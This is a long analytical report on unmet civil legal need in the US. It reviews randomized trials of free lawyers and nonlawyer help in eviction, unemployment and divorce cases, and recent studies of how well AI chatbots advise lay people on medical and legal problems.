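Some people don't want a lawyer. When HiiL and IAALS asked people why they hadn't used one, the most common answers were that it wasn't necessary, that the issue wasn't legal and that lawyers don't handle that kind of issue. LSC's higher-income sample provides a rough test of how much money matters. People with incomes of at least four times the poverty level got no legal help, or not enough, for 78 percent of their substantial problems, compared with 92 percent for low-income people. For less serious problems, the shares were almost identical, at 93 and 94 percent.

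If poor people had the incomes and attitudes of richer people, the gap might shrink by about 14 percentage points, but most of it would remain. Free advice could still help with more than 14 problems in 100. A lawyer who charges $300 an hour isn't worth hiring for a $600 dispute at any income, and better-off people who skip the lawyer for that reason might still ask a free assistant.

Many people don't think of their legal problems as legal. In a 2014 study led by the sociologist Rebecca Sandefur, interviewers spent 60 to 90 minutes with each of 668 adults in a typical American city. Two-thirds had faced at least one of 98 everyday problems with a legal side in the past 18 months, but they described only 9 percent of the problems as legal. More than half of the respondents saw their problems as bad luck, part of life or God's plan. People who saw a problem as legal were more likely to consider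 a lawyer (39 percent against 14 percent).

Sandefur's finding supports opposite conclusions depending on whether people are right that the law has little to offer them. If they are right, a lawyer's advice would be wasted, and the unmet need is partly an artefact of the survey's list of problems. If they are wrong, they stand to gain the most from advice, because one sentence could tell them about a remedy they didn't know they had. The tenant with the overstated notice, for example, would probably have told Sandefur's interviewers that she was short of money, not that she had a legal problem.

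LSC's data have the same ambiguity. Respondents thought a lawyer could help with only 24 percent of their problems, thought one couldn't help with 44 percent and weren't sure about most of the rest. Slosar treats this as a sign of low awareness, which assumes that lawyers could help with nearly everything on the list. That assumption seems too strong. A lawyer can challenge a wrongful denial of benefits, but may be able to do little for someone who owes a medical bill in full and can't pay it.

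People's views on whether a problem is legal can also change with time. A panel survey in England and Wales interviewed people twice, 18 months apart. In the first interview, people called 52 of their continuing problems legal. In the second, they called only 13 of those legal, along with 32 others they had not called legal before. An estimate of need based on these answers would count quite different people depending on when the interviews took place.

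People's own reports that they got enough help are also weak evidence. NORC asked whether people had got as much legal help "as you wanted", and LSC describes the answers as showing whether people got the help they needed. But people may want something other than what they need, such as a phone call when they need a lawyer in court, or a trial when they need advice to settle. In the panel survey, many people wrongly said they knew their rights, and had assumed that the law matched their own idea of fairness.

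Satisfaction scores have the same weakness. In a 2020 survey of low-income people in British Columbia, 62 percent were satisfied with the legal help they got and 57 percent with the non-legal help. The similar scores might mean that nonlawyers do nearly as well as lawyers, or that clients can't tell the difference. If regulators relied on such scores to judge AI assistants, they would reward the friendly ones, and JUSTICE has warned that friendlier assistants seem to make more mistakes.

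### People who asked for legal aid and did not get it

The demand is easier to see among people who have already asked for help. For four weeks in October 2021, every legal aid organisation that LSC funds recorded each eligible request it received. They counted about 147,000 problems, which LSC scaled up to 1.9 million a year. The organisations gave no help at all with 49 percent of these, or 938,000 a year. They gave some help with the other 51 percent, but expected to resolve only 56 percent of those fully. That leaves 71 percent with no help or not enough:

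49% + (51% × 44%) = 49% + 22% = 71%

The people who made these requests clearly wanted legal help and saw their problem as something a lawyer could help with. The organisations also recorded why they turned requests away. They rejected 52 percent of the unserved problems because these fell outside their priorities, which they set to stretch limited budgets. Another 18 percent met the priorities, but the organisations lacked the money to take them on. The remaining 30 percent went unserved mostly because the organisation lost contact with the person, or for similar reasons.

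So rationing left about 657,000 problems a year (70 percent of 938,000) without help. This is probably the best available estimate of the number of problems in 2021 for which low-income Americans wanted a lawyer's help and couldn't get it from legal aid. An AI assistant that answers at any hour could reach these people, and perhaps some of those who lost contact while waiting.

It leaves out people who gave up before completing the application, people who went to organisations that LSC doesn't fund, and the much larger number who never applied. It also doesn't show what happened next. Some of the people who got no help from LSC's grantees may have found help elsewhere, and some may have won on their own.

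*LSC Budget Request FY 2027* puts the number of eligible applicants whom LSC grantees turn away at "close to two million". That is about twice the 938,000 problems that the 2021 count implies, yet the request repeats the same 49 percent. The two totals may count different things, such as people and problems. Until LSC explains the difference, the 2021 count is safer to use because its method is documented.

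Most of the help that legal aid organisations give stops short of extended help, such as representation in court. In 2021, they provided general information or self-help materials for 28 percent of the problems they helped with, brief services and advice for 51 percent, and extended help for 21 percent. Rationing explains part of this pattern, so the figures don't prove that advice was enough.

### From 100 problems to those advice could improve

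The table starts with 100 problems that each affected a low-income American at least slightly and estimates how many advice alone could plausibly improve. It uses Slosar's figures except in the fifth row, which uses the HiiL and IAALS figure. Three of the inputs are about 46 percent, but they are unrelated and the match is a coincidence.

| Problems that remain | Calculation | Number | Measured or assumed |
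| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Affected the person at least slightly | | 100 | Starting point |
| Affected them substantially | 2,674 of 5,784 in the sample | 46 | Measured |
| Got no legal help, or not enough | (46 × 75%) + (46 × 25% × 66%) = 34.5 + 7.6 | 42.1 | Measured, by self-report |
| The person sought help, or cost put them off | (34.5 × 46%) + 7.6 | 23.5 | Cost measured for people, assumed for problems |
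| Would stay unresolved or end unfairly | 23.5 × 46% | 10.8 | Measured in another survey, assumed to apply here |
| The help they want is advice | 10.8 × 59% | 6.4 | Measured for people who reached a lawyer, assumed for the rest |

The estimate is about 6 problems in 100, and it is sensitive to each of the assumptions.

Many people who avoid lawyers for reasons other than cost would use a free assistant, although the fourth row assumes they wouldn't. Typing a question is far less trouble than finding a lawyer, and low-income people in the British Columbia survey thought that better information, or someone to explain the legal issue, would have helped them more than a lawyer. If people used an assistant for all 42.1 problems, the final number would be 42.1 × 46% × 59% = 11.4.

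The fifth row uses a figure that covers people of all incomes, including those who had lawyers. Poorer people resolve fewer of their problems, so 46 percent may be too low for them. In LSC's 2017 survey, people had resolved 40 percent of the past year's problems. If the other 60 percent all ended badly, the number would rise again to 42.1 × 60% × 59% = 14.9. That assumption is pessimistic because many of those problems were still in progress.

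The number in the last row, 10.8, is probably too high. Among people who talked to a lawyer, 59 percent wanted advice about their situation and 39 percent wanted representation in court. They could choose both, so at least 20 percent (59 − 39) wanted advice without representation. If only that 20 percent could manage with advice alone, the number would fall to 10.8 × 20% = 2.2.

A reasonable estimate is therefore that advice might improve 2 to 15 problems in 100. By LSC's rule, the justice gap for all problems is 93 in 100. Counting all 93 as benefits lost to restrictions would overstate the number that advice might improve by a factor of 6 to 42.

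The calculation also leaves out some benefits. It excludes the 54 problems with smaller effects, although billing errors are common and an assistant that spots one in two minutes provides some benefit. It also excludes problems whose outcome the person thought was fair. A tenant who pays $600 she doesn't owe, believing she owes it, would tell an interviewer that everything had worked out. Including such cases would raise the count, but surveys based on people's own accounts can't identify them.

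Even the 6 problems in 100 are only ones that AI advice might improve. They help set N in the loss formula but provide almost no information about its other inputs. LSC could cheaply remove some of the guesswork in its next survey by asking whether people had put each problem to an AI assistant, what they did with the answer and how the problem ended.

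## How much legal help changes outcomes

Advice might improve about 6 in every 100 legal problems, but how often it actually would is uncertain. There is some good evidence about the effect of lawyers. In a New York trial, the offer of a free lawyer cut the share of tenants with a judgment against them from 52 to 32 percent. In a Boston trial, the offer of help with unemployment appeals made no clear difference to who won, and it slowed the appeals by about two weeks. There is much less evidence about advice alone, which is what an AI assistant gives.

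### Why comparing people with and without lawyers misleads

The obvious method is to go through court files and compare how often people win with and without lawyers. Suppose 100 tenants face eviction. The 40 with strong cases win 70 percent of the time, the 60 with weak cases win 20 percent of the time, and lawyers change nothing. But lawyers prefer strong cases, so the tenants divide like this:

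| | Strong cases | Weak cases | Wins | Win rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| With a lawyer | 30 | 10 | 21 + 2 = 23 | 57.5% |
| Without a lawyer | 10 | 50 | 7 + 10 = 17 | 28.3% |

Tenants with lawyers win twice as often, although the lawyers did nothing for them. Statisticians call this selection bias.

Greiner and Pattanayak (2012), in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance*, reviewed dozens of comparisons between people with and without lawyers and rejected almost all of them. In one, the US Board of Immigration Appeals credited free lawyers with better results, although its project had picked the strongest appeals for them. Clients' own efforts to find a lawyer can also bias the comparison. Someone who keeps phoning until she finds a lawyer probably also collects her documents and turns up on time, which would help her win even without a lawyer.

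Selection bias can also make lawyers look less helpful than they are. In seven of more than a dozen studies of juvenile courts, children with lawyers were more likely to end up in custody or away from home than children without them. Judges may have appointed lawyers mainly for children they already expected to lock up. Researchers can adjust for facts in the court files, such as the charge, but not for a judge's expectations or a client's persistence, which the files don't record.

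Random assignment avoids this problem. A legal aid office with more applicants than its lawyers can serve can use a lottery to decide who is offered help. The two groups will then have about the same mix of strong and weak cases and of persistent and discouraged people, so a difference in outcomes too large to be luck must come from the offer of help.

### Free lawyers in New York's housing court

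Between September 1993 and June 1994, a paralegal approached tenants queuing at Manhattan Housing Court to answer claims for unpaid rent. A legal aid lawyer then checked that each interested tenant was poor, faced eviction and would benefit from legal support. In *The Impact of Legal Counsel on Outcomes for Poor Tenants*, Seron, Van Ryzin and colleagues (2001) used sealed envelopes to split 268 of these tenants into two groups of 134. Tenants in one group were offered a volunteer lawyer, usually from a corporate firm, and those in the other returned to their places in the queue.

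Courts entered judgments against about 32 percent of tenants who were offered legal help and 52 percent of those who were not. By the standard formula, the 95 percent confidence interval for that 20-point gap is about 8 to 32 points. Tenants offered help also missed court less often (16 against 28 percent), and their cases were less likely to have a motion filed after judgment, such as a request to postpone the eviction (13 against 29 percent). Their cases took longer (111 days against 82).

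Only 56 percent of the tenants offered a lawyer ended up with one, and 4 percent of the others found one themselves. If the lawyers produced the whole 20-point gap, having a lawyer cut the rate of judgments against tenants by 20 ÷ (0.56 − 0.04) = 38 percentage points. Seron and colleagues did a related calculation and reported a smaller effect of 29 points, with judgments against 22 percent of tenants with lawyers and 51 percent of those without. Rounding can't explain the difference. The 20-point gap is the safer figure because it depends only on the random assignment.

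The 38-point figure could also be too high because some tenants in the offer group got advice or a paralegal's help instead of a lawyer. If that helped them, the calculation wrongly counts the benefit as an effect of having a lawyer. The researchers had planned to test advice and paralegal help separately, but they dropped the plan after legal aid staff said they couldn't tell which cases needed a lawyer and which needed less. Separate tests might have measured how much advice alone helps tenants.

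The legal aid lawyers' account is still some evidence of what helped. They mentioned working out how much rent the tenant really owed, getting time to pay, chasing the welfare agency for missing payments and winning rent reductions for disrepair. An assistant could explain to the tenant with the overstated notice how to work out the rent owed. The other tasks involve dealing with a landlord or an agency, which the lawyers thought was extremely difficult without representation.

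Seron and colleagues measured outcomes using court records, which don't show what happened to the tenants afterwards. Some tenants may have stayed in their homes despite a judgment against them, and others may have left without one.

### Unemployment appeals in Boston

The Harvard Legal Aid Bureau, run by law students under the supervision of licensed lawyers, helps people at hearings on disputed unemployment benefits before an administrative law judge. Between 2008 and 2010, Greiner and Pattanayak randomly chose which of 207 eligible callers would be offered representation. After weighting for the changing odds of an offer during the year, 76 percent of the 78 callers with an offer won, compared with 72 percent of the 129 without one. Their preferred interval for the effect of an offer on the win rate runs from a decrease of 6 percentage points to an increase of 9.

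In 2006, an earlier study of people who attended hearings in the same system found that claimants with a representative had a win rate 19 to 24 percentage points higher than those without one. That study covered every kind of representative, while the trial tested one clinic's offer, but much of the difference between their results is probably due to selection bias.

The offer increased the time from interview to decision from 37 days to 53. Roughly a third of the bureau's clients had a valid claim that the state had wrongly denied, so the delay probably made those clients wait longer for money while they had no wage.

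Representation may still help in unemployment appeals. The bureau gave the people it turned away phone numbers for other legal services, and about 39 percent of those people probably found a representative, compared with more than 90 percent of the people it offered to represent. Since the offer changed whether someone had a representative for only about half the group, the effect of having one could be about twice the effect of the offer.

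The callers also seem to have had unusually good prospects. According to J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomised evaluations, claimants statewide win 47 percent of the appeals they bring. Among claimants in the trial who appealed and were not offered the clinic's help, 65 percent won. People who find a student clinic and complete a phone interview within days of a denial may need its help least.

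The students had no licences either, so this trial also tested supervised nonlawyers. It gives little reason to think that the students hurt their clients' chances of winning, and no good evidence that they improved those chances.

### Two eviction trials with opposite results

Greiner and Pattanayak worked with the statistician Jonathan Hennessy on two trials in Massachusetts that compared full representation by a lawyer with more limited help. *How Effective Are Limited Legal Assistance Programs?* (Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy, 2012) describes the trial held mostly in a specialist Housing Court. All 184 people facing eviction first got either a clinic of one to two hours, including help with court forms, or a meeting with a staff lawyer. Then 85 of them were chosen by lot and offered full representation, averaging 12.4 hours of a lawyer's time. The other 99 could use a "lawyer for the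 day", who negotiated for them in the hallway and in mediation, which took an estimated 1.7 hours.

The extra 10.7 hours of legal help made no detectable difference to who kept their home, the money involved or the burden on the court. Greiner and colleagues acknowledge that the trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but they argue that a legal aid office that turns away most applicants should still care whether an expensive service produces large effects.

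*The Limits of Unbundled Legal Assistance* (2013) reports the companion trial, which had 129 participants in an ordinary District Court. Nearly all of them had received help with the forms, and some were also offered full representation by a lawyer. About two-thirds of those with the offer kept their homes, compared with about one-third of those without it.

The courts worked differently, which may explain why a full lawyer mattered so much more there. In the Housing Court, staff sent people straight to a housing specialist who pressed both sides to settle, and the judge pushed them again if that failed. Only seven of the 137 cases that reached court had a hearing with evidence. J-PAL's *Legal Representation and Housing Court Cases in the United States* suggests that this left lawyers little room to influence the result, and that the lawyer-for-the-day programme may also have been good.

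The offices differed as well. In *Randomized Evaluation*, slides comparing the two trials, Greiner, Pattanayak and Hennessy describe the District Court office as seeking out and screening clients, and its lawyers as aggressive and confrontational. Two trials that differed in several ways are not enough to tell which difference mattered most.

An older pair of trials suggests that the effect of a lawyer depends on the court. Stapleton and Teitelbaum (1972) randomly offered lawyers to children in two juvenile courts. In one, the offer cut the rate of delinquency findings from 56 to 40 percent. In the other it had no visible effect, which the researchers attributed to judges who ran informal hearings and discouraged lawyers from asserting their clients' rights.

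The comparison group matters just as much. The New York trial compared having a lawyer with getting almost no help, while the Housing Court trial compared having a lawyer with getting help from a clinic and a cheaper lawyer. A null result in the Housing Court trial could mean that limited help provided most of the benefit of full representation, or that neither helped much. Telling these apart would require a third group that got no help, which the trial lacked.

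### Newer evidence on eviction, and the role of rent money

New York City later gave low-income tenants free lawyers, one group of zip codes at a time, so researchers can compare trends in areas that had the programme with trends in areas still waiting for it. This is weaker evidence than random assignment because the areas may have been changing in different ways. *The Effects of Legal Representation on Tenant Outcomes in Housing Court*, which uses data from 2016 to 2019, reports that tenants who gained lawyers were less likely to lose possession, owed less and faced fewer eviction warrants. *The Effect of Access to Council on Evictions* finds that evictions fell by 23 percentage points, with no significant rise in rents. Together, the two studies make it less likely that the 1990s result was a fluke of one small project.

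Housing lawyers may help tenants partly by securing rental assistance for them. The economists Aviv Caspi and Charlie Rafkin ran a randomised trial of lawyers for tenants in Memphis, and a government emergency housing fund expired during the trial. They discuss what this showed about when lawyers help in *How Lawyers and Rental Assistance Impact Eviction Cases* (2026), an episode of the podcast Proof Over Precedent. They say that money alone may fail without someone to make sure it reaches the landlord.

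The consultancy Stout (2025) reported that Connecticut tenants who received extensive free legal services achieved 73 percent of their goals in 2022 and about 60 percent in 2025. The legal aid providers attributed the decline to the loss of rent assistance. Stout had no comparison group, so the decline could have other causes. But if the providers are right, an estimate of the benefit of legal help from a year with generous rent aid will be too high for a year without it, whether the help comes from lawyers or software.

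*Legal Aid in the Eviction Context* (2025) registers another trial, a randomised offer of free counsel in two Tulsa zip codes from 2020 to 2024. The researchers made the registration public in October 2025, after the trial had ended, so it can't show that they chose their outcomes before seeing any data. *Testing Unbundled Legal Services in Housing Court* registers a pilot in Albuquerque in 2021 that is more directly relevant to advice.

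### Self-help materials

Written self-help materials are the closest thing to an AI assistant that researchers have tested in trials, because the person gets the information but has to do everything else herself. The results of those trials are discouraging.

A legal aid group in Philadelphia referred some low-income people seeking a divorce to volunteer lawyers and others to self-help materials. Vogt (2019), in *A Divorce Without Lawyers Is Hard*, reports that only 5 percent of the people with the materials got divorced. Harvard Law School's *Breaking up is hard to do* reports that people with a volunteer lawyer were significantly more likely to be divorced three years later.

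Because everyone in the trial got some help, the trial doesn't directly measure the value of the materials, but it does set an upper limit. If 5 percent of the people with materials got divorced, the materials can't have produced more than 5 divorces per 100 people, even if nobody would have gotten divorced without them.

Divorce may be an especially hard test because the person has to file papers, serve them on a spouse and follow the case through, whereas a tenant may need only one good defence. An assistant that answers follow-up questions and drafts the forms might also get more people through than a leaflet would. Both are reasons to run a trial rather than assume a larger effect.

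Debt would be a useful next case. Public Citizen describes a plan to give people in Connecticut a kit on defending a collection lawsuit, correcting a credit report and negotiating with creditors. The registration, *Financial Distress Research Project*, lists a planned 1,200 participants in four equal groups but no results or public data.

### Help from people without a law licence

In *Elements of Professional Expertise* (2015), Rebecca Sandefur, the sociologist who ran the 2014 study of everyday problems, combined earlier studies of how lawyers affect the outcomes of civil cases. She found that lawyers' knowledge of the law explained little of the difference they made. They helped most when they guided people through procedures that lawyers find simple, and when their presence led the court to follow its own rules.

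The two explanations have different implications for help that doesn't come from a lawyer. A trained nonlawyer or software could teach a tenant to file an answer on time, but software can't appear in court with her and make a hurried judge check whether the notice was valid. Seron and colleagues also raised the possibility that a lawyer's mere appearance in court might be what mattered.

Sandefur's evidence is weaker than evidence from a randomized trial because most of the studies she combined compared people with and without lawyers. She tried to account for selection by calculating the widest range of effects consistent with the data. Greiner and Pattanayak objected to an earlier version of this work because it covered only cases that reached a hearing, and because the true effect could lie anywhere within such wide bounds. Her conclusion about procedure is plausible, but her work isn't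 a reliable basis for estimating the size of the effect.

Three programmes show what nonlawyers do in practice:

- **New York's court navigators** helped people without lawyers in housing and debt cases. They explained the process, helped with forms and went into the courtroom, where they could answer a judge's factual questions but not argue. Sandefur and Thomas Clarke evaluated them in *Roles Beyond Lawyers* (2016). Tenants whom navigators helped to prepare an answer raised more than twice as many defences as tenants without help. In the most intensive project, where caseworkers followed a case from start to finish, no tenant was evicted by a marshal, while the citywide rate was about one eviction for every nine nonpayment cases.
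- **Washington's limited licence legal technicians** took courses and exams and then sold family law help on their own account, including advice and the preparation of court papers. At first they could not negotiate for clients or speak for them in court. Clarke and Sandefur's 2017 evaluation relied largely on interviews, and the clients they reached were pleased with the service. Washington has since closed the programme to new entrants.
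- **Nonlawyer advisers in England and Wales** worked for charities that held legal aid contracts, alongside solicitors' firms, in subjects such as welfare benefits, debt and housing. Moorhead, Sherr and Paterson (2003), in *Contesting Professionalism*, compared the two groups using expert reviews of case files, researchers posing as clients, and client surveys. The nonlawyers generally did better work, and specialising in a subject predicted quality better than being a solicitor did.

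None of these studies can show how much the help changed people's outcomes. The navigators' help was not randomly assigned, and the caseworkers may have chosen tenants who had a realistic chance of staying in their homes. The Washington clients chose and paid for their technicians, and satisfied clients can't tell whether a lawyer would have got them a better result.

The English study comes closest to measuring the quality of advice, because its reviewers read case files and judged the adviser's work, not just whether the client won. It supports the claim that specialist nonlawyers can advise at least as well as general solicitors. But the charities also spent longer on each case, and the study didn't measure how clients would have fared with no adviser.

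### A range for each type of problem

The table gives the effect of offering help, in percentage points, and the comparison behind it.

| Problem | Help offered | Compared with | Effect of the offer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eviction, New York | Free lawyer | Almost no help | 20 fewer judgments per 100 (range 8 to 32) |
| Eviction, Massachusetts District Court | Free lawyer | Help with forms | About 30 more per 100 kept their homes |
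| Eviction, Massachusetts Housing Court | Free lawyer | Clinic and lawyer for the day | None detected; a modest effect is possible |
| Unemployment appeal | Supervised law student | No offer, though many found help | 6 fewer to 9 more wins per 100 |
| Juvenile delinquency | Lawyer | No offer | 0 to 16 fewer findings of delinquency per 100 |
| Divorce | Self-help materials | Nothing | 0 to 5 more divorces per 100, by deduction |
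| Debt, benefits, wages, custody, immigration | Any | Any | No usable estimate from these trials |

These are net effects, so a 20-point fall in judgments could mean that help saved 20 tenants in 100 and hurt none, or that it saved 25 and hurt 5. The loss formula can use the net figure directly because it already subtracts the harm to clients, but an analyst can't work out the harm rate from it. The trials' outcomes are judgments and homes kept, so an analyst still has to put a dollar value on each.

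Defensible estimates of how much advice alone helps in an eviction case range from zero to the effect of a full lawyer in the same court. In New York, the offer of a lawyer prevented 20 of the 52 judgments that would otherwise have occurred in every 100 cases, or 38 percent. If advice improved the same share of the 6.4 problems in 100 that it might help, about 2.5 would end better, or 5.7 using the high estimate of 14.9 problems. Both figures are generous because they assume that advice works as well as a lawyer and that other legal problems respond as evictions did.

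## Whether AI advice helps the people who use it

An estimate of how much AI advice helps people depends heavily on what researchers measure. It is easiest to measure how often a model answers correctly when given all the relevant facts. User studies measure whether lay people who describe a problem in their own words come away with the right answer. In a British trial, three models named a relevant medical condition 94.9 percent of the time when researchers tested them alone, but members of the public who used the same models named one less than 34.5 percent of the time. The loss formula requires data on how people fare after they get advice, such as whether a tenant keeps her home.

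### How a right answer gets lost

A test question about the tenant whose notice overstated her debt by $600 would mention the amount on the notice, the payment she made last week and the state she lives in, because its author knew that these facts mattered. The tenant doesn't know that, so she might write only that her landlord wants her out in three days.

If she leaves out the payment, the assistant can't spot the defence. If she leaves out her state, the assistant may describe a rule that applies somewhere else, and she has no easy way to notice. Even when one of the assistant's suggestions is right, she has to pick it out from the others, believe it, and file her papers before the deadline.

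The way users phrase a question also affects the answer they get. Nippon Life, an insurer, is suing OpenAI over a woman who settled a disability claim and later wanted to reopen it. As Kalish recounts the allegations, her lawyer told her that the release she had signed prevented this. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether he had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT allegedly said he had, and she fired her lawyers and used it to write a motion to reopen the case. She might have got a different answer if she had asked neutrally what a signed release does.

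### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial behind the 94.9 percent figure. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very severe headache on a night out. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

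The researchers then recruited 1,298 UK adults and asked them to act as though they had the symptoms at home. They randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group, who could use any method they normally would. Most of the control group searched the internet or relied on what they already knew.

People with a chatbot chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent of cases, no better than the control group. The control group was more likely to name a relevant condition, with odds 1.76 times as high. If 33 in 100 chatbot users named one, about 46 in 100 people in the control group did.

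This control group is a good stand-in for people under an AI ban, who could still use a search engine. Many tests of medical AI have no such group, or compare the AI with doctors.

The models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases when they had the full scenario, but transcripts show that they did so in only about 69 percent of their conversations with participants. Participants then included a relevant condition in their final answers at most 34.5 percent of the time, about half as often as the models had named one.

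Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and only seven of those participants supplied more later. The models also made mistakes. One gave a British participant part of a US phone number and then recommended Australia's emergency number. Two participants described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

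Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models offered 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34 percent were correct. Of the conditions that participants kept, 39 percent were correct, barely better than picking at random.

The participants were paid £2.25 each to act as patients. Someone with a real headache would probably describe it more fully than someone summarising a script, so real patients may leave out less than the participants did. But they may also be frightened, which the trial couldn't reproduce.

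### When the assistant asks the questions

Google tested a way to get missing information from people with real symptoms. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit app users to one of five versions of an assistant built on Google's Gemini model. In the basic version, the user led the conversation, as with ordinary chatbots. The other four versions asked for more information before giving a final list of likely diagnoses.

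An answer counted as right if the correct diagnosis was among the assistant's top five. The versions of the assistant that drew out more information were on average 27.6 percent more accurate than the basic one. Two of them followed the standard questions that doctors ask and were right 77.5 percent of the time. Two others chose their own questions and were right 72.1 percent of the time, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

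The researchers also asked doctors to read the same conversations and write their own lists, and the assistant's lists were significantly more accurate. The comparison slightly favors the assistant, because the doctors could not question or examine the patients.

Breda and colleagues could check accuracy only for users who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, so the accuracy figures leave out people who got better without seeing one and people who should have seen one but didn't. The study had no group using a search engine. It also measured only the list that the assistant produced, not what users made of it. In Bean's study, accuracy fell from 95 to 69 percent in the models' answers and then to 34.5 percent in what users made of them, and Breda's study does not cover that second drop.

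The evidence on whether lay people can recognise better advice is thinner and less encouraging. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) had five physicians and ten lay people rate chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians rated some chatbots clearly better than others, while the lay people rated them all favourably. With ChatGPT, the answers that physicians found more accurate and complete tended to be harder for lay people to understand. Fifteen raters can't settle much, but if the pattern holds more widely, users won't reliably switch to the safer product on their own.

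*CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of how chatbots advise patients on what care they need, gives an example of an unclear answer. A user writes only "I feel dizzy." The chatbot correctly asks for more information, but only at the very end of its answer, where a dizzy person could easily miss it. *CARE-Bench* also cites a 2026 poll in which 32 percent of US adults had used AI chatbots for health information in the past year. Of these, 41 percent said a major reason was to look things up before deciding whether to see a provider, so unclear advice about what to do next could affect many people.

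### Microsoft's simulated cases

The most impressive medical result of 2026 is a test score from a study of MAI-DxO that Microsoft published in *Science* in October. MAI-DxO uses several AI agents that act as a panel of doctors. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83 percent of a set of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36 percent for generalist physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, it scored 80 percent and the physicians 47 percent.

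In the hard cases described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, the AI or physician starts with a short summary and must ask for everything else. A second model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when explicitly asked for it. This tests whether the AI asks the right questions, which ordinary exam questions don't. But unlike a patient, the second model doesn't forget a symptom or misunderstand a question.

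The system can also order tests, whereas a person using a chatbot at home can't get a biopsy that way. The comparison also left out specialists, who would normally handle cases this hard, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) pointed out in *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026). According to the same article, the system did best when it ran on OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and much of the improvement came from the underlying models, with Microsoft's panel method adding to it.

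The study is strong evidence that AI can diagnose difficult illnesses from good information, but weak evidence of how much people would lose under a ban on consumer assistants. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the simulation did not establish any effect on patients, and that Microsoft plans a hospital study.

### What court filings show

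Some of the best-known AI scores on legal tests are old and come from questions written for lawyers. Shah and Levy cite research in which GPT-4 passed a simulated bar exam, and a 2023 study in which it scored 90 percent at applying a legal rule to reach a conclusion. Neither tested the model with a tenant who forgot to mention a payment. A legal version of the British trial would give people the notice, the receipt and the name of the state, let half of them use an AI assistant, and count how many in each group found the defence.

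Court records contain evidence from actual users, but people have often misreported it. Kalish's figure of over 18 percent comes from two studies, neither of which found that share among people representing themselves.

Shah and Levy ran 200 randomly chosen federal complaints from early 2026 through Pangram, a commercial AI detector, which flagged 36 of them, or 18 percent (95 percent confidence interval about 13 to 24 percent). The flagged share had risen from 1.0 percent in 2023 to 3.5 percent in 2024 and 10.5 percent in 2025. The sample included complaints written by lawyers and probably overrepresented them, because the volunteers who supply the archive it came from are often lawyers.

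Cohen-Sasson did study self-represented plaintiffs, but the estimate was the 13.9 percent mentioned earlier, and it covers only two categories of federal case.

Detection seems reliable enough to show that AI writing has become common in federal complaints, but not to identify who used it. The detector Pangram flagged only one of 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, when almost nobody could have used a chatbot. For the overall trend, that result largely answers Georgetown Law's objection that researchers had not tested the detector on legal text. Georgetown Law also objects that detectors wrongly flag writing by people who learned English as a second language. This is harder to dismiss, because most of the 800 complaints probably came from lawyers and so don't show how often the detector wrongly flags self-represented immigrants.

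Detectors also miss a lot of AI-written text. Georgetown Law cites a study in which paraphrasing cut detection accuracy from 70.3 to 4.6 percent. Cohen-Sasson used a cruder method that looks for even sentence lengths, varied vocabulary and words that chatbots favour. It flags some complaints from before ChatGPT, so the 13.9 percent is the increase over that baseline. The method flagged some people who never used AI and probably missed many who did.

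Among finished cases in Cohen-Sasson's sample, courts dismissed 61.1 percent of the flagged complaints and 53.6 percent of the others, even though the flagged ones cited more law, with a median of 6.0 citations per 1,000 words against 4.4. Among cases that reached a clear judgment, plaintiffs won 3 of the 47 flagged cases (6.4 percent) and 28 of the 333 others (8.4 percent). With so few flagged cases, this comparison provides almost no evidence about whether AI changes a plaintiff's chance of winning.

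Shah and Levy compared self-represented cases from the years before and after ChatGPT's release. Among cases that ended within 180 days, dismissals rose from about 60 to 63 percent, settlements rose from 20 to 23 percent, and losses fell from 19 to 13 percent. Wins stayed below 1 percent.

The two studies can both be right. Cohen-Sasson's method misses people who took a chatbot's advice but wrote their own complaints. They fall in the comparison group, so the dismissal gap may partly reflect careless use of AI. The gap may also reflect the selection bias that misled studies of lawyers, because people with weak claims may rely more heavily on AI.

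A bigger difficulty is that the unflagged complaints are the wrong comparison for many users, since some of them would not have sued at all without AI. Cohen-Sasson found that 79 percent of the flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared earlier in the sample, compared with 70 percent of the unflagged ones. For a person who would not otherwise have sued, a 23 percent chance of a settlement could be a gain even if other plaintiffs do better.

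In Shah and Levy's counts, self-represented cases that ended within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to about 4,000, and settlements among them rose from 390 to 900. By a rough calculation, the additional 2,000 cases included 510 settlements, or about a quarter, compared with a fifth of the cases before. This is some evidence against the idea that AI mainly brings hopeless claims to court, though nobody knows how many of the additional plaintiffs used AI or how much they received.

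Judges' impressions are mixed too. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, Vera Scanlon, a federal magistrate judge in New York, said that self-represented litigants were filing better pleadings and more informed responses. She also described a brief that seemed sensible at first but cited nonexistent cases. Strom reported that no database tracks how often self-represented people win with AI's help.

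| Study | What it measured | AI involved | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft AI | Test score on simulated hard cases | Best with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 | 83%, against 36% for generalist physicians |
| Breda and colleagues | Diagnoses from users' own descriptions | Gemini, with 2.0 Flash in the basic version | 27.6% more accurate when the assistant drew out more information |
| Bean and colleagues | What users concluded | GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ | No better than the control group |
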